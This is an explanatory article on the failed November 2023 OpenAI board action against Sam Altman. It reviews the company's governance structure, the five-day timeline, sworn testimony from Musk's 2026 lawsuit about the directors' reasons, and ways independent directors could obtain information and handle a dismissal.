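# What the failed 2023 OpenAI board action taught about safety-minded independent directors

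## What happened at OpenAI in November 2023?

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. On 17 November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days, the board agreed to take him back. By then, almost all the staff had threatened to leave, and investors, especially Microsoft, had pressed for his return. Three of the four directors who voted to dismiss him left the board.

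OpenAI's directors had this power by design, and very few companies have anything like it. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) say they know of only three firms that have raised money from investors while letting self-appointed people override those investors for the sake of a social mission sharply at odds with profit: the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI, and OpenAI's rival Anthropic. They call the people who hold such power "mission guardians". The week in November 2023 therefore bears on whether directors whose job is to put a mission ahead of profit can do that job when it matters.

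### The 2019 structure

Elon Musk, Altman, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit corporation. A nonprofit has no owners, and its board of directors must make sure that the organisation serves its purpose. OpenAI's board was self-perpetuating, meaning that the directors chose their own successors and no shareholder or other outsider could vote them out.

Donations did not cover the computing power that the research needed, so in March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" subsidiary. Investors and employees could hold stakes in it, but their returns were capped, at 100 times their investment for the first round of investors. Anything above the cap went to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the subsidiary. Investors and employees signed agreements that the subsidiary's obligation to the OpenAI Charter, the organisation's statement of principles, came first,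 "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake".

Investors also received a blunter warning, reproduced by Fried and Reiter, that they could lose everything and would be wise to view the investment "in the spirit of a donation". One stated reason was that nobody could be sure what role money would play after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Microsoft still invested $1 billion in 2019 and later committed up to $13 billion. It had no seat on the board, although by Fried and Reiter's account it owned 49% of the subsidiary.

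OpenAI also allowed only a minority of its directors to hold financial stakes in the subsidiary at any one time, and only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict. These rules relied on the idea of an independent director, generally a board member who is not an employee or manager and has no financial interest likely to compromise their judgment.

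Every director, independent or not, has a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act with care and loyalty towards the organisation and, in a nonprofit, its mission. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, explained this to a jury in May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its charitable purpose. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported his testimony that a nonprofit board oversees the managers but does not manage the organisation itself. He said that choosing and judging the chief executive is one of the board's most important tasks, and that it may properly dismiss one who is not advancing the mission. Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer, and OpenAI contested much of the rest of his testimony, but this part describes the ordinary role of a nonprofit board.

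Fried and Reiter conclude that in 2023 OpenAI's directors appear to have had no obligation except to carry out the mission. They find no fiduciary duty that would have stopped the directors from harming investors. This partly changed in October 2025, when the business became a public benefit corporation (PBC), as OpenAI's *Our structure* sets out. A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance investors' returns, the interests of the people the company affects, and a stated public benefit.

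### The six directors

By November 2023 the board had six members, three who ran the company and three who were independent. BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos* pointed out that this was an unusually small board for a company reportedly worth $80 billion.

| Director | Main position | Independent? | Seat after the settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | No | Lost it; regained it in March 2024 |
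| Greg Brockman | President of OpenAI and chair of the board | No | Lost it |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist of OpenAI | No | Lost it |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer website | Yes | Kept it |
| Helen Toner | Strategy director at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology | Yes | Lost it |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Yes | Lost it |

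Toner and McCauley were safety-minded directors, known for their concern about the risks of advanced AI. Both had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Many of them consider a catastrophe caused by AI among the most pressing dangers. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker close to the movement, before turning to AI policy at Georgetown. McCauley, who joined OpenAI's board in November 2018, had been a trustee of Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, and had advised the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group. Both were still legally independent, since neither worked for OpenAI or held equity in it.

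The board had nine members at the start of 2023, but three left within months, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Loses Director With Exit of Republican Hopeful Hurd* (2023). They were Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn; Shivon Zilis, an executive at Musk's company Neuralink; and Will Hurd, a former Texas congressman who was running for president. Hoffman announced his departure in March, citing conflicts with other AI investments, though Loeber, in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, notes that Hoffman's LinkedIn profile dates it to January. Loeber dates Zilis's resignation to 23 March and Hurd's to 13 July. All three seats were still empty in November.

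A majority of OpenAI's directors could remove any other director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. The board had six members, so the three independent directors and Sutskever had exactly the four votes they needed. On a board of nine, they would have needed a fifth.

Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, which records his sworn testimony of 1 October 2025 for Musk's lawsuit. He said he had not planned it because it was not feasible until "the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam". Altman may have helped create that majority. Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI's board*, citing unnamed people, reported that Altman had insisted on Hoffman's departure, and suggested that Hoffman might have had the stature to prevent the dismissal.

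### From Friday to Tuesday

In the autumn of 2023, Sutskever shared his view of Altman's conduct with the three independent directors in private conversations. One of them, most likely D'Angelo, then asked for supporting screenshots. Sutskever compiled a 52-page memo about Altman and sent it to the three by self-deleting email, along with a similar memo about Brockman.

At about noon California time on Friday 17 November, the directors told Altman on a video call that they were removing him as chief executive and from the board. They also removed Brockman, who was not on the call, as chair of the board. They wanted Brockman to stay on as an employee, but he resigned the same day. The board then said in a short statement that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its work (OpenAI, 2023). It gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief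 technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft learned of the decision only minutes before the public did.

On Saturday 18 November, Microsoft was privately pressing for Altman's return, although it had publicly reaffirmed its partnership with OpenAI. OpenAI's senior managers and other investors, led by the venture firm Thrive Capital, were also pressing for his return. At a meeting around this time, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, accused the directors of breaching their fiduciary duties, arguing that it could not be their duty to let the company die. Fried and Reiter, citing *The New York Times*, quote one director as replying, "The destruction of the company could be consistent with the board's mission." Sutskever later testified that the speaker was Toner and that her words were, if anything, more direct. He said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which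 the statement would be true, but did not think November 2023 was such a case.

That weekend the board also held a call with Anthropic's leaders about merging the two companies under Anthropic's leadership. The talks ended almost immediately. Sutskever said under oath that he had opposed the idea, that the other directors had been "a lot more supportive", and that he recalled Toner as the most supportive of all. The Marketing AI Institute reported that Toner publicly denied having made the call happen and said Sutskever was wrong about the other directors' support for a merger.

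On Sunday 19 November, Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate. The talks failed, and the board appointed a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, who had run the livestreaming site Twitch. The four directors told employees in a memo that they stood by the dismissal as the only way to defend the mission. Within hours, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, responded by announcing that Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues", would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team.

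On **Monday 20 November**, OpenAI's employees sent the board a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. They complained that the board had replaced Murati within two days of appointing her, after the company's leaders had worked "around the clock" to find an agreed way out. They told the directors, "you are incapable of overseeing OpenAI" (quoted in InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*). Murati signed, as did Sutskever, who said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal, which left three directors refusing the employees' demands.

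Published counts of the signatories differ mainly because the number kept rising through the day. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) gives about 500 at first and more than 700 by Monday afternoon. The round figure of 700 in many later accounts, including Fried and Reiter's, fits the afternoon count. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) gives the fullest count with a clear date, 747 of 770 employees (97%) by the end of Monday.

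Late in the evening of Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return as chief executive under a new initial board (quoted in PBS's *Sam Altman reinstated as OpenAI CEO with new board*). It was already Wednesday on the East Coast, so some accounts date the settlement to 22 November. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, chaired the new three-member board. The other members were Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo, the only member of the old board to remain.

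Altman and Brockman returned to OpenAI without board seats. OpenAI confirmed the arrangement on 29 November, when Murati returned to her post as chief technology officer. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

### Why did the board dismiss Altman?

People have explained Altman's firing in three ways: that he was not honest with the board, that the directors thought he was being reckless about safety, and that it was a personal quarrel. The evidence for these explanations varies widely in quality. For two years, most of it came from press reports citing unnamed sources. Several participants then testified under oath in Musk's lawsuit, and their testimony remains the best evidence available. The case did not settle why Altman was fired, because it concerned OpenAI's charitable mission rather than the firing itself. KTVU's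 *Live updates* reported that it ended in May 2026, when the judge adopted an advisory jury's verdict and dismissed Musk's claims.

Most of that testimony is about candour. On the first page of the memo, Sutskever had accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Under oath, he confirmed that he had believed this and had thought Altman should be dismissed. In a recorded deposition that the jury saw on 7 May 2026, McCauley described "real doubts" among the directors about whether they could believe Altman, The Mendocino Voice reported. McCauley also spoke of Altman's resistance to oversight, worries that senior managers had brought to the board, and repeated crises that stemmed from his behaviour. Toner also described a pattern of behaviour in her evidence, according to Fortune (2026). Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former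 technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) quotes Murati's testimony about her concern that Altman was "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person".

Four witnesses is a lot, but they are less independent of one another than they look, because most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo came from Murati, and the memo went to Toner and McCauley. But Sutskever had no obvious monetary reason to damage OpenAI's chief executive when he testified, because his financial interest in the company had grown since he left. He had also founded a rival AI company by then.

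An outside investigation also supports the view that the board removed Altman over a lack of candour. In December 2023 a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings, but not a full report. WilmerHale found that the board's original statement had accurately described its reasons, and that the cause was a breakdown of trust between the directors and Altman. It also found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The summary expressly states that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or OpenAI's finances.

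That last finding conflicts with the story most people heard at the time, in which cautious directors had tried to stop a reckless chief executive. That story rests mainly on press reports. In the days after the dismissal, journalists described a struggle between people who wanted to sell products quickly and people who feared that AI might endanger humanity. Some, again relying on unnamed sources, linked the dismissal to a research project called Q*, about which staff had reportedly warned the board. Fried and Reiter rely on the same reporting when they write that safety was at least part of the motive. They qualify this claim with "apparently" in some places but state it flatly in another.

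Safety does appear in the sworn evidence, but less prominently. One section of Sutskever's memo accused Altman of lying to Murati about what Kwon thought of a safety review. The Deployment Safety Board carried out such reviews before models were released, and the model in question was GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever conceded under oath that he did not know whether it had gone through the review. McCauley testified that she increasingly doubted whether the nonprofit was really overseeing the business at a time when "the stakes were going to get a lot higher". On this evidence, the directors had stopped believing what Altman told them, some of which concerned safety, and were not trying to halt a particular dangerous product. Unlike the "reckless chief executive" version, this reading fits both the testimony and most of WilmerHale's findings.

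The case for a personal quarrel starts with an article Toner published in October 2023, which criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. The press reported that Altman and Toner clashed over it, and Sutskever's deposition partly supports this. He recalled thinking the article was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish. He also said that he had discussed with Altman whether Toner should leave the board, and that at one point he had supported her leaving. Altman and Sutskever had their own friction. The press reported that Altman had reduced Sutskever's role that October, and Sutskever testified that Altman had told him and a colleague, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run.

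Personal conflict may have sharpened everything else, but it is hard to treat as the whole explanation. Sutskever sided with Toner even though he had recently been willing to see her go, which would be odd if the vote had simply followed personal loyalties. OpenAI's lawyer hinted at a different sort of conflict when she questioned him. She had him confirm that Toner had links to Open Philanthropy, that Open Philanthropy had links to Holden Karnofsky, a former OpenAI director, and that Karnofsky was married to Daniela Amodei of Anthropic. Sutskever had only "vague knowledge" of the first link, and such links are not evidence of why anyone voted as they did. Fried and Reiter allow that the directors may just not have liked Altman, and add that people's real motives are sometimes hidden even from themselves.

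## How can outside directors learn what the chief executive does not tell them?

The directors' doubts about Altman mattered so much because he was their main source of information about the company. Outside directors have other jobs and learn most of what they know about the company from the managers they oversee. Sutskever testified that he had not dealt often with Toner or McCauley in 2023, and that McCauley came to OpenAI's offices about as often as the board met. He believed Toner lived across the country in Washington at least part of the time.

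OpenAI's nonprofit structure works only if its managers are truthful with the board. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that she was "cautiously optimistic" about the structure when she joined, but that it needed leaders who kept the board informed. By late 2023 she no longer thought OpenAI had such leaders. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* quotes her as saying of the information the board received, "We did not have a high degree of confidence at all."

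Directors of an ordinary company can also listen to shareholders and watch sales and profits. OpenAI's nonprofit had no shareholders, and its directors could not have learned from good sales figures whether a product had skipped its safety review.

### What Altman allegedly kept from the directors

Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from screenshots on Twitter, according to The Verge's live coverage of the trial (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). She was not surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little, but she concluded that Altman was not motivated to help the directors oversee him. Zilis, also a director then, testified that the "entire board" had voiced extreme concern about the lack of communication. Zilis is not a neutral witness, since she works for Musk and, as Khaleej Times notes, is the mother of four of his children. But she and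 Toner agree on this point, and both were describing what they themselves had or had not heard. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were also directors and presumably knew about the launch, so the complaint is that the outside directors were not told.

The second allegation, listed among Toner's claims by Fortune (2024), is that Altman said he had no financial interest but did not tell the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies. He gave up control of the fund in April 2024. At the trial he said he had never received any money from it. According to Lopatto and Field (2026), he explained that he had held the controlling position temporarily because he was the only executive without OpenAI equity, and putting anyone else in it would have caused tax problems. That would explain why he held the position, but not why the directors did not know about it. OpenAI had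 rules on which directors could vote when investors' interests and the mission diverged, and those rules depended on the directors knowing one another's finances. Tech Brew reported that Altman also acknowledged an indirect stake in OpenAI itself, through an investment by the startup incubator Y Combinator.

Murati gave the clearest sworn account of a false statement about safety, though Altman made the statement to her, not the board. In *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*, Peters (2026) reported her testimony that Altman had said OpenAI's legal department saw no need for a new model to go through the Deployment Safety Board. She checked with Kwon and found that what Kwon was saying and what Altman was saying "were not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure the review happened.

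Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, put a stronger version to Schizer, the nonprofit expert, asking him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. According to Piedmont Exedra, Schizer answered that a board cannot accept such conduct even if the model turns out to be safe. Murati's testimony supports the claim that Altman misreported the legal advice, but it contradicts the claim that OpenAI skipped the review if she was talking about the same model. That seems likely, because the section of Sutskever's memo on GPT-4 Turbo used her screenshots.

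Microsoft released a version of GPT-4 in India through its search engine, Bing, before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team, testified that this model was not a huge risk but that the company needed to set strong precedents before the technology became more powerful. TechCrunch counts the episode among the red flags that led to Altman's dismissal. Microsoft made the release, so the lapse was not obviously Altman's fault, but directors responsible for safety would still want to hear quickly that a partner had bypassed the company's safety process.

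The last allegation concerns what Altman told one director about another. After Toner's article appeared in October 2023, Altman told Sutskever that another director had suggested Toner should resign. That director, whom TechCrunch identifies as McCauley, denied saying so, according to Field and Lopatto (2026). *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) quotes a 2024 podcast interview in which Toner said Altman "started lying to other board members" to push her out. This allegation was the easiest to check, because the directors only had to ask one another.

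Global News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies in trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026) quotes Toner as saying there was "no one single cause" for Altman's dismissal, only a pattern in his honesty and his resistance to oversight. Field and Lopatto's live summary of her evidence, however, made the Startup Fund the main reason.

Altman rejects this picture of him. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he told the jury on 12 May 2026. He said he felt bad about the "misunderstandings" with the board. When Molo put it to him that people he had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, he replied, "I have heard people say that," according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. His lawyers later complained to the court of "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations". The jurors did not have to choose between these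 accounts because they decided, in less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late, Michigan Public (2026) reported.

### How the evidence reached the board

The outside directors had long known about some of these incidents. Toner said in her podcast interview that Altman always had an innocuous-sounding explanation, so the four who dismissed him took years to conclude that they could not believe him. She testified that the process leading to the dismissal started when Sutskever contacted her with serious concerns of his own. Sutskever was a senior colleague who worked with Altman every day, and he was now telling the directors that their suspicions were right.

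Those conversations led Sutskever to write a 52-page memo about Altman. In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of The New Yorker reported a file of roughly 70 pages. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* describes that file as memos about both Altman and Brockman, so the larger figure probably counts both memos.

The memo's sourcing is a bigger problem than its length. Much of the content was second-hand, and some was third-hand. The passage about why Altman had left Y Combinator rested on what Murati told Sutskever about her conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap. Sutskever did not ask Lightcap about it. He also did not ask Kwon about the safety review or speak to Diane Yoon, who had sat in on meetings between Murati and Altman. His memo suggested colleagues the directors might talk to, including Bob McGrew and Nick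 Ryder, but he recalled no discussion with the other directors about doing so.

OpenAI's lawyer asked him why he had not checked with the people he named. "It didn't occur to me," he said. He had "fully believed" what Murati told him. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this", and called second-hand knowledge "an invitation for further investigation".

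None of this makes the memo false, and when Murati gave evidence herself, she confirmed the episode about the safety review and agreed that Altman had set executives against one another. But she had not drawn Sutskever's conclusion from it. She described her criticism as "completely management related", wanted Altman to stay as chief executive, and said the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted". Murati also told The New Yorker that she had shared what she was seeing with the board, so the directors did not get all of her account through Sutskever. Still, Murati, the source of much of their evidence, did not think it justified firing Altman, and within three days she was opposing the board.

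The directors did little to test the evidence in other ways. Field and Lopatto reported that Toner acknowledged the directors had not let Altman or Brockman give their side and had not pulled either man's personnel file. They had a reason to involve few people, since anyone they questioned might have warned Altman. Sutskever testified that he had kept the memo from Altman because, if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

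Once directors suspect a chief executive, they may have no good way to find out more without revealing their suspicion. It is better to build other sources of information before then. For example, a director who already reviews the safety records every month can keep doing so after becoming suspicious without alerting the chief executive.

### Other sources of information

The head of a safety team can report directly to the outside directors on a fixed schedule, with the chief executive out of the room for part of the meeting. In 2023, the directors would probably have learned of the India release quickly this way, and they might have discovered the disagreement over what the lawyers had said. These reports would not have revealed who owned the Startup Fund.

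OpenAI adopted a version of this within weeks of the crisis. Its Preparedness Framework of December 2023 created a group of staff whose safety reports would go to the company's leaders and the board at the same time. The board's Safety and Security Committee came later. This arrangement causes some confusion about who is in charge, since safety staff who lose an argument with the chief executive will be tempted to reopen it with the directors. The bigger weakness is that managers can close the team. In 2024, OpenAI disbanded its AGI readiness team and its Superalignment team, which worked on keeping advanced AI under human control. A reporting line is much more secure if managers need the directors' consent to dissolve the team or dismiss its head.

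Outside directors can hear from staff through an anonymous hotline. OpenAI announced one for employees and contractors in March 2024, when it published the summary of the WilmerHale review. In October 2024 Anthropic promised its staff an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of its safety policy, although those reports go first to a company officer and reach directors only in certain cases. A hotline costs little, and if OpenAI had had one in 2023, the board might have learned what happened in India, or about what McCauley called a "toxic culture" in which others copied Altman's dishonesty, before Sutskever came forward.

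But an anonymous tip has the same weakness as Sutskever's memo, and the directors may not be able to question the person behind it. People also have to trust whoever receives the tip. Even Sutskever, a director himself, held back until he thought the board would listen. Other employees had money to lose. Hetzner describes exit agreements under which former staff could lose equity they had already earned if they criticised the company. Altman said OpenAI had never taken anyone's equity back and he had not known about the provision. The provision was not aimed at complaints to directors, but it would have discouraged people from speaking up.

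**Giving the board its own staff and lawyers** is the remedy that best fits what went wrong with the memo. A lawyer answering only to the outside directors could have interviewed Kwon, Lightcap and Yoon, read the personnel files, and separated what Murati had seen from what she had heard. There is a similar arrangement for accounting under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which lets the audit committee of a listed US company hire its own advisers at the company's expense and requires it to have a confidential channel for employees' complaints about accounting. These rules did not apply to OpenAI, which was a private company, and they do not cover complaints about AI safety.

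OpenAI can easily afford a few salaries for board staff. The bigger problem is that managers may treat the staff as spies and tell them less. Discreet inquiries can also leak, though an established office that asks questions all year attracts less notice than a law firm that suddenly arrives. OpenAI's new board hired its own investigators, the law firm WilmerHale, but only after the dismissal and only for that one review.

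OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware law already lets directors inspect a corporation's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to their role. If that right extended to the OpenAI Startup Fund, a request for the fund's ownership papers would have quickly shown who owned it. Directors could have found the standard exit agreement just as easily. But a director has to know what to ask for, and one who assumes the company owns a fund is unlikely to ask for its ownership papers.

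Standing access to records would help directors more than a right to request them. Directors could have a login to the register of safety reviews, the executives' declarations of outside interests, and the standard contracts. This would give them more to read and increase the risk of leaks, which is a serious worry for a company whose rivals would like to see its research. OpenAI said in March 2024 that it had strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy, which should bring any future arrangement like the OpenAI Startup Fund to directors' attention without anyone having to look for it.

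**Outside audits.** An auditor can compare a list of released models with a list of completed safety reviews, and the India release would have stood out. Auditors of a company's accounts routinely ask about executives' interests in related businesses, so they might have found the fund. They would not have learned what Altman said to Sutskever about McCauley. Anthropic's October 2024 policy committed the company to commissioning an outside review, roughly once a year, of whether it had followed its own safety procedures. A yearly check is slow for a company that releases models every few months, and auditors need access to sensitive systems. Auditors also have a reason not to upset a chief executive who chose them.

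None of these measures would reliably have warned the directors about ChatGPT's launch. A written list of what managers must tell the board in advance would have done so, or at least made their silence a clear breach. The list should include product launches and deals with companies in which executives have invested. Zilis testified that she was concerned about one such possible deal, with the nuclear energy company Helion, in which both Altman and Brockman had invested. An evasive chief executive might ignore the list, but the directors could then prove the breach from the launch date and the missing notice, without needing anyone's screenshots.

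## How should a board prepare and explain the dismissal of a chief executive?

OpenAI's directors deliberated for weeks before dismissing Altman, then carried out the dismissal in about a day. *OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's (2024) notes on Toner's podcast interview, reports her saying that they had considered it for more than a month. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that the four directors signed a document on Thursday 16 November that ended Altman's employment and named Murati interim chief executive. They told Altman at noon the next day, and the public knew within the hour.

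Lopatto and Field reported Altman's testimony that on the call the directors told him only that he had not been consistently candid, and that they were not going to get into why. He said he warned them that announcing it in a blog post would cause chaos and was "a terrible way to execute" the decision, but they told him it was too late to stop it. Altman has an interest in making the directors look careless, but they gave the public no more explanation than they gave him. They wrote on OpenAI's website that they had followed "a deliberative review process", had the "utmost confidence" in Murati and expected "a seamless transition".

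Microsoft learned of Altman's dismissal minutes before the public did. Toner acknowledged at the trial that the directors had taken no input from Microsoft or any other investor or customer, according to Field and Lopatto. They also left out Brockman, who chaired the board. *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps* (MacLellan, 2023) quotes Evan Epstein, a governance specialist at UC Law San Francisco, asking, "Wait a minute, the chairman didn't know?" Leaving Brockman out is easier to defend than Epstein's reaction suggests, because Sutskever had written a critical memo about Brockman too, and Brockman resigned in support of Altman the same day.

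Employees learned little more over the weekend. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told them in a memo that the dismissal was not about "malfeasance or anything related to our financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices". He blamed a breakdown in communications between Altman and the board. In their own memo on Sunday, the directors wrote that Altman's "behavior and lack of transparency" had made it hard to supervise the company, but they still gave no example. By then, as Field describes, people on X had spent two days inventing explanations.

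### Did the directors need to keep it secret?

The directors kept their plans secret mainly because they feared what Altman would do. In The Verge, Lawler quotes Toner as saying it was clear to all of them what would happen "as soon as Sam had any inkling" of their plans. Gizmodo reported that they expected him to undermine the board before it could act, so they told almost nobody except their legal team.

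The directors were right to worry about the vote. They needed four votes out of six and had exactly four, so Altman could have stopped the dismissal by winning over one of them. Sutskever changed sides within three days of the dismissal, and he might have changed sides beforehand if Altman and his colleagues had reached him first. Altman also fought back much as the directors had expected. The New Yorker reported that he enlisted a communications consultant, lawyers and Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb, to plan his return, and that he repeatedly insisted that the directors who had voted against him resign.

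But secrecy was useful only until the vote. From Friday afternoon Altman knew enough to organise, while the employees and investors whose support the directors needed still had no clear explanation. Mowshowitz adds that the directors had talked for weeks without a leak. He argues that they could have used that time to prepare clear statements with their lawyers and ask the executives who had complained to go on record. A draft explanation kept confidential by their lawyers would have given Altman no more warning than the discussions themselves.

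Legal risk is a more ordinary reason for saying little. A board that publicly accuses its chief executive of lying risks a lawsuit, and Altman wondered in a text to Murati whether the directors were "ramped up for crazy lawsuits" against him. Yet the board's phrase "not consistently candid" already accused him of dishonesty. The directors took on some of the legal risk of that accusation but got little of the benefit, because nobody could judge whether it was fair. Saying little did not spare them legal pressure either. In an interview reported by Fortune (2023), Toner described an "intimidation tactic" by a company lawyer who was trying to get her to bring Altman back.

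The directors also had sources to protect, above all Murati, and Sutskever feared that his memos would leak. Toner later complained that Murati "seemed totally uninterested" in telling her team how much her conversations with the board had mattered. The directors had apparently left it to Murati to reveal her part, and she chose not to. Naming her against her will would have been unfair and would have discouraged other employees from confiding in directors.

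Still, the directors could have cited the ChatGPT launch and the OpenAI Startup Fund as examples without exposing anyone. They knew firsthand what Altman had not told them about each, and documents could have supported both points, which would also have reduced the legal risk.

These examples may not have won employees over. When Toner gave them in 2024, the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda called her account "absolutely damning", while Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, asked, "How is it damning?" Mowshowitz thinks cases built from many incidents often have this problem, because critics can judge the whole case by its weakest incident. That is a reason to choose the examples carefully and publish them together rather than publish none. Joshua Achiam, another OpenAI employee, thought the dismissal was a mistake but not an unreasonable one. He also thought that, right or wrong, the directors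 owed employees and other stakeholders a clear and convincing explanation.

### What did the WilmerHale review find?

WilmerHale found that the old board had dismissed Altman "on an abridged timeframe", without advance notice to key stakeholders, a full inquiry, or a chance for him to answer the directors' concerns, according to OpenAI's March 2024 summary. The directors had expected his removal to ease problems among the managers and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. Bret Taylor, the new chair, told reporters that the review had also found that the directors acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

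The criticism of the process is credible because people on both sides of the dismissal support it. Toner acknowledged that the directors had not heard from Altman or Brockman. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. These accounts are hard to reconcile with the "deliberative review process" that the directors had announced. In an article on the lessons of the crisis, the law firm Foley & Lardner reads that phrase as an attempt to show that the directors had met their duty of care, which required them to inform themselves properly before deciding. Its lawyers doubted that they had. The directors seem to have discussed the evidence for several weeks but barely checked it.

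WilmerHale found that concerns about product safety had not caused the dismissal. Taylor repeated this finding in May 2024 in response to Toner's interview, but as Mowshowitz points out, it does not contradict what she said. She had complained that Altman gave the board false information about the company's safety procedures. A director can lose trust in a chief executive over that without thinking any particular product is dangerous. WilmerHale's finding therefore does not show how much of the lost trust came from what Altman had said about safety.

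A full report might have settled this, but OpenAI published only the summary. According to Robertson and colleagues, former director Shivon Zilis testified that her greatest concern about the aftermath was that the firm had not, in her view, told the public what really happened. The New Yorker reported that many employees and executives had expected a written report. Altman recalled that the directors who joined later had received oral briefings, though someone involved disputed this.

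A board can reasonably keep such a report private, because witnesses may speak more freely in confidence and opposing lawyers can use a written report in court. But the two directors who oversaw the review, Taylor and Larry Summers, had joined the board through the same deal that brought Altman back. OpenAI announced at the time that they had chosen WilmerHale, and after the review they recommended that the full board endorse Altman's return. This does not show that they influenced the findings, some of which were awkward for Altman. But outsiders have to trust a summary issued by people with a stake in its conclusion, and cannot see which incidents WilmerHale examined or whether it thought Altman had lied.

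### Who was supposed to run the company?

The directors had chosen Murati as successor without making sure that she would defend their decision. According to Brockman's public account, she learned of the dismissal the night before. Toner testified that Murati did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" what it had done. Toner said that Murati "was waiting to see which way the wind would blow" and did not realise that her own support would make the decision legitimate.

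The directors should have dealt with the problem behind that complaint before Friday. They seem to have assumed that because Murati had criticised Altman so sharply, she would want him gone, when in fact she wanted him to manage better. If they had asked her whether she would stand in front of the staff and say that the board was right, they would have learned that they needed either to wait or to find somebody else.

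Fortune (2023) reported that the board's interim chief executive soon tried to rehire Altman, whom she had replaced. She refused to sign the directors' Sunday memo. Between Sunday evening and Monday morning, she and Altman exchanged 78 text messages about whether he could return, and she told him she hoped that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, could "help undo this". Her name was first on the employees' letter.

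The directors also struggled to find a permanent replacement. The press reported that Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, turned them down. Emmett Shear accepted on Sunday. "New guy is rando twitch guy," Murati texted Altman. Shear had run a large technology company but had no following at OpenAI. The directors had evidently not shown him their case. According to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, he threatened to resign unless they gave him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing. Within four days the directors had appointed two people to succeed Altman, and neither would defend his dismissal to the staff.

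### The merger talks with Anthropic

Field and Lopatto reported that the directors also discussed merging OpenAI with its rival Anthropic and making Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, the head of OpenAI. Toner testified that she thought the idea was "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". Sutskever, who had opposed it, said that Anthropic had at first expressed "excitement", The Information reported, but Amodei turned the board down, according to press reports.

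The idea was less strange for OpenAI than for an ordinary company. In its Charter, OpenAI had promised that if a safety-conscious project with similar values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. Amodei also knew the company, because he and his sister Daniela had been senior managers there until 2020.

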